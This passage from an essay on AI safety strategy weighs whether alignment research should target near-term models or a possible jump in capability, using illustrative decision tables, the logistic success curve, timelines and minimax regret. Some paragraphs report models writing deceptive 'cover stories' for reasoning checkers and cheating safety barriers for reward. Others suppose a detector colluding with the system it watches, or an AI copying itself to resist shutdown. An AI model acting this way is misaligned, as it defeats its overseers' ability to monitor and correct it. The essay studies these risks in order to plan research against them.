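The harm that Narayanan and Kapoor describe depends heavily on which policy a government picks. A cap on what the largest companies may build wouldn't obviously reduce competition, but an expensive licence probably would, because only large companies could afford it. The harm also applies much less to research. Studying how to align a superintelligence doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model, and if the risk is speculative in their sense, research is how people would find out whether it is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that compromise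 over research funding is healthy.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that gradual effects at first don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct. If AI is abnormal, slowing one's own defences while adversaries improve their attacks would be especially dangerous.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. In a note from September, Narayanan still expects people to remain a bottleneck even once AI does every task that anyone can specify, because the work between those tasks is hard to write down. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people many points at which to exercise control. A fully closed loop, with no people in it, could remove the bottleneck, so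 he considers it a much more important target for regulation than thresholds of computing power. If he is right that no company is close to closing the loop, a rule against doing so would hardly inconvenience anyone, and little would be lost if the precaution proved unnecessary.

### Preparing only for the expected level

A programme that underprepares may find out what it needs too late to develop it. Ord lists kinds of work that take years to produce results, such as training students, doing foundational research and building a new field. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. If no one had started building it before today, a government that saw the need for those practitioners could not produce them within a year, however much money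 it spent.

Suppose a safety method takes eight years to develop and a jump in capability comes in 2035. A group that starts in 2026 has the method ready in 2034. A group that waits for a warning sign in 2030 has it ready in 2038, three years too late. But if the jump comes in 2028, both groups fail and starting early makes no difference. Underpreparing therefore does the most harm when the jump comes late enough for slow research to have finished. This weakens the case for slow, ambitious research when it rests on superintelligence being very near. Christiano's response to a near date avoids this problem. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. MIRI drew a similar conclusion when it turned from research to policy.

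Underpreparing also leaves developers dependent on oversight, which the experiments on transfer showed becomes less reliable as the gap between the system and its overseers widens. AI Futures Project thinks monitoring and restricting AI systems is valuable early on, when they are close to human level, because it buys time for something better. Beyond that level, it compares the problem to espionage. A good password and some caution with email will protect most people from ordinary hackers, but not from a national intelligence service that has targeted them. Intelligence services protect themselves from each other partly by checking whether their own agents are loyal, and loyalty is roughly what alignment means.

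Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders are better placed than this suggests, because defenders can inspect the system's internals and put several barriers in its way, and because advances in AI improve the detection of deception as well as deception itself. That is plausible as long as the AI systems doing the detecting are trustworthy. If the same flawed training produced the detector and the system it watches, the two might cooperate against their developer.

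People who say it is better to overprepare are usually thinking of mistakes that can't be undone. Most AI failures so far have been reversible. In 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, and its owner took it down briefly and then put it back. That remedy works only if the owner can still switch the system off. Developers may not get a second attempt with a system that has copied itself onto computers around the world and can persuade or pay people to protect it.

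### The tsunami at Fukushima

In the 1960s, engineers designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that had reached a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile. By 2002, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had raised the figure to 5.7 metres. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

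In 2008 TEPCO made an internal estimate of a much worse case. A government panel had said that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along that stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake could cause a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Experts disagreed about whether an earthquake like that could really occur there. TEPCO's managers asked a society of civil engineers to study the question further and built no new defences in the meantime.

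On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high reached the plant. It flooded most of the backup generators and the electrical equipment, the cooling failed, and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people left their homes, and some places are still uninhabitable.

TEPCO's mistake was close to planning for the likeliest level. It had an estimate for the extreme case but no agreed probability, and it treated the lack of agreement as a reason to wait. It could have acted without resolving the disagreement. A higher sea wall would have taken years, but moving some generators uphill or making their rooms watertight would have been quicker and fairly cheap.

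People still disagree about whether preparation would have worked. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable to evacuees. Most of the judges reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2008 estimate would probably have failed, because the earthquake was far stronger than the estimate assumed and the water flooded parts of the site that the estimate had shown staying dry. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster. Fukushima also stands out partly because the wave came, while engineers must have calculated many other extreme waves that never arrived and so received little attention.

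### What staff at the AI companies fear

The staff Mills interviewed for the news site Axios in November 2026 worry that their own companies are underprepared. According to these sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models internal permanently, and some fear that executives will put profit before safety.

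One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety schemes stop working. Like Pachocki, the sources find models' written reasoning less and less reliable, and say the most advanced models have sometimes written a "cover story" for the people checking their reasoning. They also say models may get around safety barriers if cheating earns a higher reward.

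OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to do more work on security.

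Anthropic is right about the risk of using models internally. Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but if the company's own engineers use it to build the next model, a loss of control could directly affect more capable systems.

Someone who favours aiming at superintelligence can take the report as evidence that companies relied for too long on methods suited to weaker models. A supporter of the stepwise approach can answer that staff noticed the danger before release, which is how the approach is supposed to work. Both readings are reasonable, because the sources describe failures of control in tests but no catastrophe. The report can't show whether five more years of theoretical work on superintelligence would have produced a method that these companies could use now.

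### Whether underpreparing is always worse

Underpreparing is a worse mistake than overpreparing if it leads to an irreversible loss, such as human extinction, that preparation would have prevented. The money and time lost to overpreparing can be recovered. The argument is weaker if the loss is reversible or if preparation would not have prevented it.

In the invented table, the hard-target programme raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a jump world from 20% to 45%, so those 25 points are all that is lost by choosing the near-term programme. If the research had only a 10% chance of producing a usable method, but such a method would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 70%, the hard-target programme would add an average of 5 points in a jump world and still give up 10 in a gradual one. Overpreparing would then be the bigger mistake, even though the catastrophe would be just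 as terrible. The earlier rough calculation for worst-case alignment research, which relied on invented odds, gave a 6 to 13% chance of a usable method. That would make the average gain 3 to 6.5 points, also below 10.

Research can be useful without producing a finished method, so this calculation is probably too harsh. A failed attempt might persuade governments to stop a dangerous project, or turn up a better way to test for deception. But a supporter of the hard-target programme has to argue for benefits like these and can't rely on the size of the disaster instead.

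The damage might also be reversible, in which case the two mistakes can be compared by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For example, a jump in capability might be confined to one skill, such as hacking, and cause damage that people can repair. If the jump led to attacks costing $50 billion, and five years of precautions cost $100 billion in delayed products (these figures are again invented), the precautions would have cost more than they saved even if they had prevented every attack.

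Overpreparing can also do lasting damage. A government that takes central control of AI because it fears superintelligence may keep that control after the fear has passed, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the concentration of power as one of the main dangers of AI. Distrust can also last for decades. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes sustained effects of the events of 1976 on people's willingness to seek vaccines. In AI, a prominent false alarm in 2027 could lead people to ignore a better-founded warning in 2035 and underprepare.

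### Backing a method that fails

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, compares a different pair of mistakes: ignoring an alignment programme that would have worked (a false negative) and pursuing one that unexpectedly fails (a false positive). Worley expects advanced AI to end in either great success or existential catastrophe, with little in between. A false negative would then delay safe AI somewhat, while a false positive would lead people to build an unsafe system they believe is safe, which is vastly worse. All else equal, researchers should therefore accept more false negatives to get fewer false positives.

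This means relying on as few uncertain assumptions as possible. If one plan needs five things to be true and another needs four, and each has an independent 80% chance, the first has a 33% chance of working and the second 41%. When researchers have to assume something, Worley wants them to choose the assumption that would do the least harm if false. For example, Worley prefers an AI designed to stay uncertain about moral facts to one designed to rely on them. The uncertain AI could still learn about moral facts later, while the other might go badly wrong if there are none.

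Worley's other main example shows why the condition "all else equal" matters. He recommends that researchers assume an AI has a mind, even though methods without that assumption look safer because they should work whether or not it has one. He thinks those methods are unlikely to succeed at all, and if he is right, choosing them to avoid false positives is of little use.

Near-term and hard-target programmes can both produce false positives, so Worley's rule favours the hardest plausible level less clearly than it seems to, even though a method that works there depends on fewer hopeful assumptions about how capable AI will be. A near-term method may pass every test on today's models and fail on a stronger one. A method for superintelligence may rest on an elegant argument with a mistake that no experiment will reveal beforehand.

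The rule also applies more strongly to using a method than to funding one. A failed research programme wastes some salaries, and becomes catastrophic only if a developer trusts the result and builds the system. A funder can therefore back ten doubtful programmes quite safely, provided developers demand much stronger evidence before relying on any of them.

Worley's claim that false negatives do little harm also depends on everyone waiting until a safe method exists. If funders reject the only programme that would have worked, and a competitor builds superintelligence anyway, the false negative ends in the same catastrophe as the false positive.

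## Weighing targets by probability and by the difference work makes

Anyone willing to estimate the probability of a capability jump can compare the near-term, hard-target and split programmes directly. If that probability is p, the probability of a gradual world is 1 − p. A programme's expected value is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, averaged over the two worlds and weighted by their probabilities. For the near-term programme, this is 95 × (1 − p) + 20 × p, or 95 − 75p. All the percentages in this running example are invented.

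| Programme | Gradual world | Jump world | Expected value | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 95 | 20 | 95 − 75p | 87.5 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Hard-target | 85 | 45 | 85 − 40p | 81 | 73 | 61 |
| Split | 92 | 37 | 92 − 55p | 86.5 | 75.5 | 59 |

The near-term programme is best if p is below 0.15, the split programme if p is between 0.15 and about 0.47, and the hard-target programme if p is higher. At p = 0.3, the gradual world is more than twice as likely as the jump world, but the near-term programme designed for it comes last, three points behind the split programme. At p = 0.48, the best plan is to spend everything on the jump world, even though it is slightly less likely than the gradual one.

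Moving half of the near-term programme's budget to superintelligence loses 3 points in a gradual world and gains 17 in a jump world, so it is worth doing unless the gradual world is nearly six times as likely as the jump world. Moving the other half loses 7 more points and gains only 8, so it is worth doing only if the gradual world is at most slightly likelier.

The split therefore does well because of an assumption that the first half of the money buys more than the second half. If every dollar bought the same improvement, the split would score 90 in a gradual world and 32.5 in a jump world, and it would never beat both of the other programmes. Diminishing returns are plausible in research, since people usually try the most promising ideas first. But they might not apply to a project that needs a minimum size. If it takes forty people to build a method for superintelligence, a team of twenty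 may produce nothing useful.

Nobody knows p, but the choice in this example doesn't require a precise estimate. A funder who estimates p at 0.2 and one who estimates it at 0.45 would both choose the split, though funders at 0.1 and 0.6 would still disagree. Maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing without p. The other six numbers are a bigger problem, because planners don't know how much research would help in either world, and a change in those numbers can matter more than a change in p.

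### The logistic success curve

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by MIRI's Yudkowsky, uses computer security to suggest where research helps most. An investor has put money into a trading-drone company whose boss takes no interest in security. She hopes that some advice might raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. A security expert answers that good advice might multiply the odds of success by five, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, which would still leave the chance of success practically zero. The expert would think it well worth looking for improvements to a project that started at 15%.

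The same fivefold improvement in the odds has very different effects depending on the starting point:

| Chance of success before | Odds before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 9% | 7 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 56% | 36 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 83% | 33 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 99% | 4 |

To turn this into a formula, let a be the amount of alignment progress, d the difficulty of the problem and P the chance of success. The *logistic success curve* is

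P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

The odds of success, P ÷ (1 − P), then equal e^(a − d), so each unit of progress multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. The slope of the curve shows how much a little extra progress adds to P. Differentiating with respect to a gives e^−(a − d) ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))², which is the same as P × (1 − P). This is 0.25 when P is 50%, its highest value, and it falls towards zero at both ends. (A large improvement does the most good from a lower starting point, about 31% for a fivefold one, because it carries the odds across the steepest part of the curve.)

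In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris concludes from this that people who put the chance of catastrophe below 50% should work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and people who put it above 50% should work on worlds that are better. He credits Mary Phuong with a related distinction between believing that things will go badly and choosing to work on the cases where they do. Someone who works on a jump for this reason can agree that it's unlikely, but can't also believe that the jump world is hopeless.

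The slope applies within a single world, so a planner has to multiply it by that world's probability. With p = 0.3 and the chances of success under the near-term programme, the product is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.033 for the gradual world and 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.048 for the jump world. A little extra progress therefore does more good in the jump world, even though that world is less likely. If the chance of success after a jump were 2% instead of 20%, the jump world's product would drop to about 0.006. The two products are equal when that chance is about 13%.

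This helps explain the large asymmetry in the running example. Switching from the near-term programme to the hard-target one divides the odds of success by about 3.3 in a gradual world and multiplies them by about 3.3 in a jump world. But it lowers the success rate by only 10 percentage points in the gradual world and raises it by 25 in the jump world, because the curve is flatter at 95% than at 20%. Now suppose the near-term programme had only a 2% chance in a jump world, and the other programmes improved the odds by the same factors as before. The hard-target programme would reach 6%, and the split wouldn't overtake the near-term programme until p reached 0.54, so a planner with p = 0.3 would be right to aim at the likeliest world.

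The best target may be a capability level between the likeliest and the hardest. Suppose the jump world is split into two equally likely worlds, a moderate jump with a 38% chance of success and an extreme jump with a 2% chance, so that the average is still 20%. With p = 0.3, the moderate jump scores highest at 0.035, followed by the gradual world at 0.033 and the extreme jump at 0.003. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2023, when it aimed mainly at scenarios of intermediate difficulty.

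Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the safety community had focused too much on overly optimistic worlds, and that it was reasonable to focus on desperate worlds "because that's where a lot of the risk lives". That is a good reason to look at those worlds, but it doesn't settle where to work. If p = 0.3 and the chance of success after a jump is 20%, the jump world contains 87% of the total risk. If that chance falls to 2%, the jump world's share of the risk rises slightly to 89%, while the benefit of a little extra progress there falls by a factor of eight.

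### Whether the curve has the right shape

Nobody has the data to estimate the shape of the curve. Yudkowsky supports it mostly with an intuition about security projects, and Shlegeris offers it only as a view someone might hold.

The curve represents a guess about how hard the problem might be. P is the chance that researchers have already made enough progress to solve the problem, so additional progress helps only if the true difficulty lies just beyond what they have achieved. In the logistic formula, the possible difficulties cluster around a single middle value. Suppose instead there's a 50% chance that existing techniques are enough and a 50% chance that the problem needs thirty more years of research. P is then 50%, where the logistic curve gives the highest return, but another year of work would change almost nothing.

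The curve can also be wrong near the top. A 5% risk in a gradual world might consist of ten separate dangers of half a percentage point each, such as poisoned training data or a badly secured server. If each takes a month to remove, the tenth month of work reduces the risk about as much as the first.

The case for leaving nearly safe worlds alone, however, is stronger than the case for abandoning nearly hopeless ones. A world with a 95% chance of success can gain at most 5 percentage points, whatever the shape of the curve. A world with a 2% chance could still gain 98, so anyone who calls work there useless has to argue that the problem is too hard for the work to help much. MIRI has argued this about technical research, but it is a claim about alignment and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

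The comparison also assumes that a month of work produces the same progress in either world, which is doubtful. Researchers who prepare for a gradual world have more realistic models to test on. If that made them one and a half times as productive, the gradual world's score would rise from 0.033 to 0.050 and overtake the jump world's. But few people have worked on superintelligence, so there may be more easy ideas left to find. People can at least use the record of actual research to argue about productivity, whereas they may never know the shape of the curve.

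### Leverage and the date of arrival

*Leverage* is how much an extra unit of work improves the outcome if a particular scenario occurs. Most published arguments about it compare arrival dates rather than capability levels. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor considered three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

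People who favour working on the early scenario often say that it is more neglected and that the risk of an AI takeover is higher there. MacAskill and Taylor think these people should also consider how well the future would go without a takeover, because preventing one does more good if the surviving world does well. They therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of a future without a takeover.

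To estimate that value, each of them guessed the chances of avoiding several other disasters. In one, fewer than twenty people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, which they considered more likely if AI arrives early and improves quickly. The others included pandemics, great-power war, leaders with bad values, and societies that commit too hastily to the wrong values.

| | AI research automated by 2027 | By 2035 | Value of 2035 relative to 2027 |
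|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.29 |
| MacAskill's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 1.54 |

Cutting the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

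These are rough guesses, as MacAskill and Taylor say. They thought a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have ranked the early scenario first. Their ratios are close even though their absolute estimates differ almost fivefold, which is somewhat reassuring, but they exchanged arguments, so the estimates aren't independent. They regard the multiplication itself as the main lesson.

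To apply the same correction to the running example, suppose for illustration that avoiding catastrophe is worth 1.4 times as much in a gradual world as in a jump world. The split is then best when p is between about 0.20 and 0.55, rather than 0.15 and 0.47. A planner with p = 0.3 would choose the split either way.

Leverage also depends on whether a person contributes expertise or money. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject can achieve enough extra risk reduction to justify focusing on early arrival. Money is less useful in that scenario because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well with no time to train anyone, so they suggest that funders concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. A slower rise in capability would also make it more likely that funders could pay for research by large numbers of AI systems that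 people still control.

Resources would also have longer to grow. The effective altruism community, which MacAskill and Taylor use as their example, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. Nine years of that would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. But governments and other donors would probably spend more too, and the best opportunities might be gone. The note is also almost a year old. The end of 2027 is now about one year away, down from nearly two, so someone who still needs a year of training can contribute little to the early scenario.

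### The case for working on early arrival

Greenblatt thinks most people in the field should focus on short timelines. He argues that early arrival is neglected, and that it is easier to prepare for because the companies, training methods and politicians will probably be much the same as now. He also expects most kinds of work to have more leverage in riskier worlds, and thinks people plan better when a problem feels concrete and close.

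Greenblatt also considers early arrival fairly likely. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15% earlier. He describes these guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable".

Leverage can outweigh a fairly large difference in probability. Greenblatt has roughly endorsed the view that 15% of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. Suppose work is three times as effective in the early period as in the middle one, and a third as effective in the late one. After weighting, the early period's share rises from 15% to 44%, and the late period's falls from 40% to 13%. These results depend mostly on the multipliers, which are crude guesses.

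Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks that work aimed at late arrival is usually less useful if AI comes early. This seems right for people and organisations. MacAskill and Taylor agree that a research community built for 2028 could turn to other problems in 2035. The argument is less convincing for technical methods, because some kinds of oversight and alignment training have transferred badly. A team that learned to monitor the models of 2028 would have valuable experience for monitoring those of 2035, but it might have to replace its tools.

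Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument about work that makes a surviving world better, such as preventing coups. MacAskill and Taylor think this work has the most leverage if AI arrives late, because the world is then more likely to survive and benefit from it. Greenblatt leans toward the opposite view but is very uncertain.

### Why a date is only a partial stand-in for a capability level

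A planner who accepts all of Greenblatt's arguments still has to choose a target level. That choice is connected to timing, because an early start would probably also mean a steeper rise in capability.

Suppose there's a 40% chance that AI comes early, and that the chance of a jump is 50% if it comes early and 20% if it comes late. The overall probability of a jump, p, is then 0.32, and the split programme is best. If the planner learned that AI was coming early, p would rise to 0.5 and the hard-target programme would be best. If the planner learned that it was coming late, p would fall to 0.2 and the split programme would still be best. In this invented case, the arrival date matters only because it changes the probability of a jump.

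The date also affects how much each programme can achieve. The hard-target programme gains 25 points over the near-term one in a jump world, but that might take ten years of research. If early arrival left time for only 10 of those points, the two programmes would tie at p = 0.5. An earlier expected date could therefore make a planner more worried about a jump while making slow research on it less useful.

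"Early arrival" can also refer to systems at very different capability levels. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats all humans on the job in about 2033. Once he saw the first milestone, he would expect the second probably within a year. His median dates are further apart because each forecast includes some very slow scenarios. Human experts could perhaps check the work of automated AI researchers, but not the work of the systems those researchers might build a year later.

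In a comment on Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), David Manheim argued that superintelligence could be far off even if an early form of AGI comes soon, and that aligning the early system doesn't necessarily solve the problem for the later one. If he's right, someone could be confident that early AGI is coming soon and still not know which research programme to fund.

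Greenblatt's reasons for focusing on short timelines could reasonably lead someone to either research programme. Early systems will probably resemble today's, which makes near-term methods more useful. But worlds where powerful AI arrives early may also be riskier, which is a reason to look for methods that would still work after a jump in capability.

### Ord's advice for planners

In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that planners hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. People who already work on AI safety may have gone too far, betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it.

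Timing gives another reason to start with the early scenarios. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2031 or 2041, and a team wants to prepare for both. If the team spends the next five years preparing for 2031 and AI doesn't arrive then, it will still have ten years to prepare for 2041. It can't do this in the opposite order, because 2031 will have passed. The exception is work that takes more than ten years, which has to begin now to be ready by 2041.

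Ord suggests multiplying a slow project's expected benefit by the chance that the project finishes before transformative AI arrives. In March he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a five-year project, such as a book, keeps 80% of its expected benefit. It is still the better choice if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. At about the same time, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research, a different milestone, at 50% within five years. With that number, the slow project would have to do twice as much good as the quick one.

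Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so a factor of two may not change which one they should choose. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years would still be right to choose it about half the time after allowing for the chance of early AI. He separately allows for neglect, since AI safety work may be worth more today than later, when more people will be doing it. This advantage of working early sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

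The discount treats a project as worthless if AI arrives first, which may undervalue unfinished research. Nesov argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could help direct the AI researchers who take over. If an unfinished project kept 30% of its value, the five-year project would be worth 86% of its full value on Ord's odds and 65% on Greenblatt's.

AI could also make early research unnecessary by doing far more of it later. Ord considers a topic on which AI systems have a 50% chance of doing over a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the results. That chance cuts the expected value of working on the topic now by about half. If returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the topic should get about half as much total effort as an equally important one that AI won't take over. If the chance is 90%, it should get about a tenth as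 much. A planner who hopes to leave research on aligning superintelligence to automated researchers should therefore still do some of it now, but less than otherwise.

If transformative AI arrives late, we will also need alignment methods that don't depend too closely on the present. Nine years before Ord's essay there were no large language models, and the next nine could bring different training methods and different leading companies. A research programme that works very well for the chatbots of 2027 might be of little use to whoever builds transformative AI in 2035.

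In an interview in July, Ord recommended that individual researchers specialise in early or late scenarios while the field as a whole covers every plausible date. People who can achieve something soon should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. He thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. Their choice could still have been right given what they knew.

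The same advice applies to capability levels. If one group works on the next few models and another works on superintelligence, the research programme is already split between the two levels. Specialised groups may do better than two groups that each try to do both, because mathematicians working on worst-case guarantees need different skills from engineers testing coding agents.

Specialists have to pay attention to the balance of the whole field. In the running example with p = 0.3, moving the first half of the budget from near-term work to superintelligence raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 3 points, but moving the second half lowers it by 2.5. If nearly everyone works on the next few models, the next researcher should probably work on superintelligence. But if a hundred researchers all move at once, some should go back. Knowing which situation the field is in would take a decent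 count of who is working on what, and Ord says the full portfolio is hard to know.

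## Maximin and minimax regret

Funders who can't agree on the probability of a capability jump can use a decision rule that doesn't require one. The two best-known rules of this kind are maximin and minimax regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces maximin to a 1950 book by the statistician Abraham Wald. Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed the book a year later. He thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst case and suggested the rule now called minimax regret.

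### How the rules work

The function w(c, s) gives the result of plan c in world s. In the running example, that result is an invented percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

A planner who uses *maximin* finds each plan's worst result and chooses the plan whose worst result is highest:

choose c to maximise [ min over s of w(c, s) ]

*Minimax regret* is based on how far a plan falls short of the best available plan, d, in the same world:

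regret of c in s = [ max over d of w(d, s) ] − w(c, s)

The planner finds each plan's largest regret and chooses the plan for which it is smallest:

choose c to minimise [ max over s of the regret of c in s ]

| Programme | Result in gradual world | Result in jump world | Worst result | Regret in gradual world | Regret in jump world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 95 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
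| Hard-target | 85 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Split | 92 | 37 | 37 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Maximin therefore leads to the hard-target programme, and minimax regret leads to the split.

All three programmes do worst in the jump world, so a planner using maximin would ignore the gradual world and act as though a jump were certain. If the hard-target programme's result in the gradual world fell from 85 to 46, this planner would still choose it, although it would then score 49 points lower than the near-term programme in the gradual world and only 25 points higher in the jump world. Its largest regret would rise to 49, so a planner using minimax regret would still choose the split.

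A programme's largest regret also limits how much expected value a planner can lose by choosing it without using probabilities. Whatever the true chance of a jump, the split's expected value is at most 8 points below that of the best of the three programmes. The near-term programme's can be as much as 25 points below.

### When maximin is reasonable

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked when regulators should use maximin, with AI as one of his cases. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense only when the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options almost impossible to accept. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option brings you either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings you either $50 or a slap on the wrist.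 If you know nothing about the odds, the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

The choice of a target level for alignment research fits this poorly. The hard-target programme guarantees at least a 45% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and nobody would be indifferent to improving on that. Choosing it also raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in a gradual world, so the planner risks catastrophe with either target.

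Sunstein thinks Rawls's conditions make the case for maximin almost trivial, since everybody would remove a possible catastrophe if they had to give up almost nothing to do so. Real precautions often require large sacrifices. He suggests comparing how much an option improves the worst case with how much the planner gives up by choosing it. This requires only a rough sense of the two amounts, not probabilities. In the running example, moving from the near-term programme to the hard-target one gains 25 points in the worst world and loses 10 in the gradual one, which is a decent case for maximin. Moving from the split to the hard-target programme gains 8 and loses 7, which is so close that a planner who thought the gradual world more than slightly likelier would refuse.

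Economists often object that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection where the odds are truly unknown, because nobody can then say that the chooser is refusing a good bet. He worries more about cases with many possible catastrophes, where a society that spends whatever it takes to remove the first one may have nothing left for a terrible but not catastrophic hazard that is 90% likely. He also notes that earlier writers' model cases for maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more.

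### Why minimax regret favours a mixture

The programmes considered so far allow only three ways to divide the budget. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) considers a health planner who can give each of two treatments to any share of the patients but doesn't know which is better. Under maximin, the planner generally gives everyone the same treatment. Under minimax regret, the planner uses both. If everyone gets treatment A and B turns out to be better, every patient has received the worse treatment. A mixture guarantees that some patients get the worse treatment, but it reduces the largest possible loss.

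To apply this to alignment research, let h be the share of the budget that goes to superintelligence, and assume for now that every dollar buys the same improvement. In a gradual world, regret is then 10h, because the full hard-target programme gives up 10 points there. In a jump world, regret is 25(1 − h). Raising h makes one of these larger and the other smaller, so the largest regret is lowest where they are equal:

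10h = 25(1 − h), so h = 25 ÷ (25 + 10) ≈ 71%

The largest regret is then about 7.1 points, and no other division can guarantee less. If the chance of a jump were 2/7, the average regret would be 5/7 × 10h + 2/7 × 25(1 − h), which is about 7.1 for every value of h, and a plan's largest regret can't be smaller than its average.

The 71% doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of a jump or on diminishing returns, which were the reason for splitting the budget by expected value. If every dollar bought the same improvement, a planner who maximised expected value would spend everything on near-term work when the chance of a jump was below 2/7 and everything on superintelligence when it was higher. With equal returns, an even split has a largest regret of 12.5, worse than the hard-target programme's 10.

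The original table has diminishing returns. If results change linearly between the three programmes, the best share for superintelligence is two-thirds, and the largest regret falls to about 5.3.

Some choices can't be divided between plans. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment may require a planner to treat everybody alike. Similarly, a funder can pay two AI teams, but a government must either permit a training run or forbid it. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formulas for comparing planners who can mix plans with planners who can't. If two plans have largest regrets of 25 and 10, a planner who can mix them can hold regret to 25 × 10 ÷ (25 + 10), the same 7.1, while a planner who must pick one can do no better than 10. Choosing between the plans with a weighted coin would in theory do as well as mixing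 them, since the formula uses average results, but I doubt that many funders would choose their superintelligence policy that way.

The medical comparison is also imperfect. When a doctor divides patients between two treatments, some of them get the better one, whichever it is. Dividing a research budget gives everyone the same middling chance of avoiding catastrophe, and everyone shares the same outcome. The arithmetic still applies because it uses only probabilities, but the intuition against putting all your eggs in one basket applies less well.

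### A rejected option can change the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two plans can depend on a third plan that the planner doesn't want. Suppose somebody proposes pausing the development of more capable models. Using invented numbers again, say the pause gives a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe in a jump world but only 60% in a gradual one, perhaps because less careful developers use the time to catch up.

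| Programme | Regret in gradual world | Regret in jump world | Largest regret | Largest regret before the pause was an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Hard-target | 10 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Split | 3 | 33 | 33 | 8 |
| Pause | 35 | 0 | 35 | – |

Under the rule, the planner now chooses the hard-target programme. The planner rejects the pause, but adding it to the options has moved the whole research budget to superintelligence.

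Critics call this irrational. We would suspect a mistake if a diner chose fish over chicken, then switched to chicken on hearing that the kitchen also had beef. News of the beef could justify the switch if it showed that the restaurant was better at meat than the diner had thought. Adding the pause as an option gives no such information. The split is still 7 points better than the hard-target programme in a gradual world and 8 points worse in a jump world.

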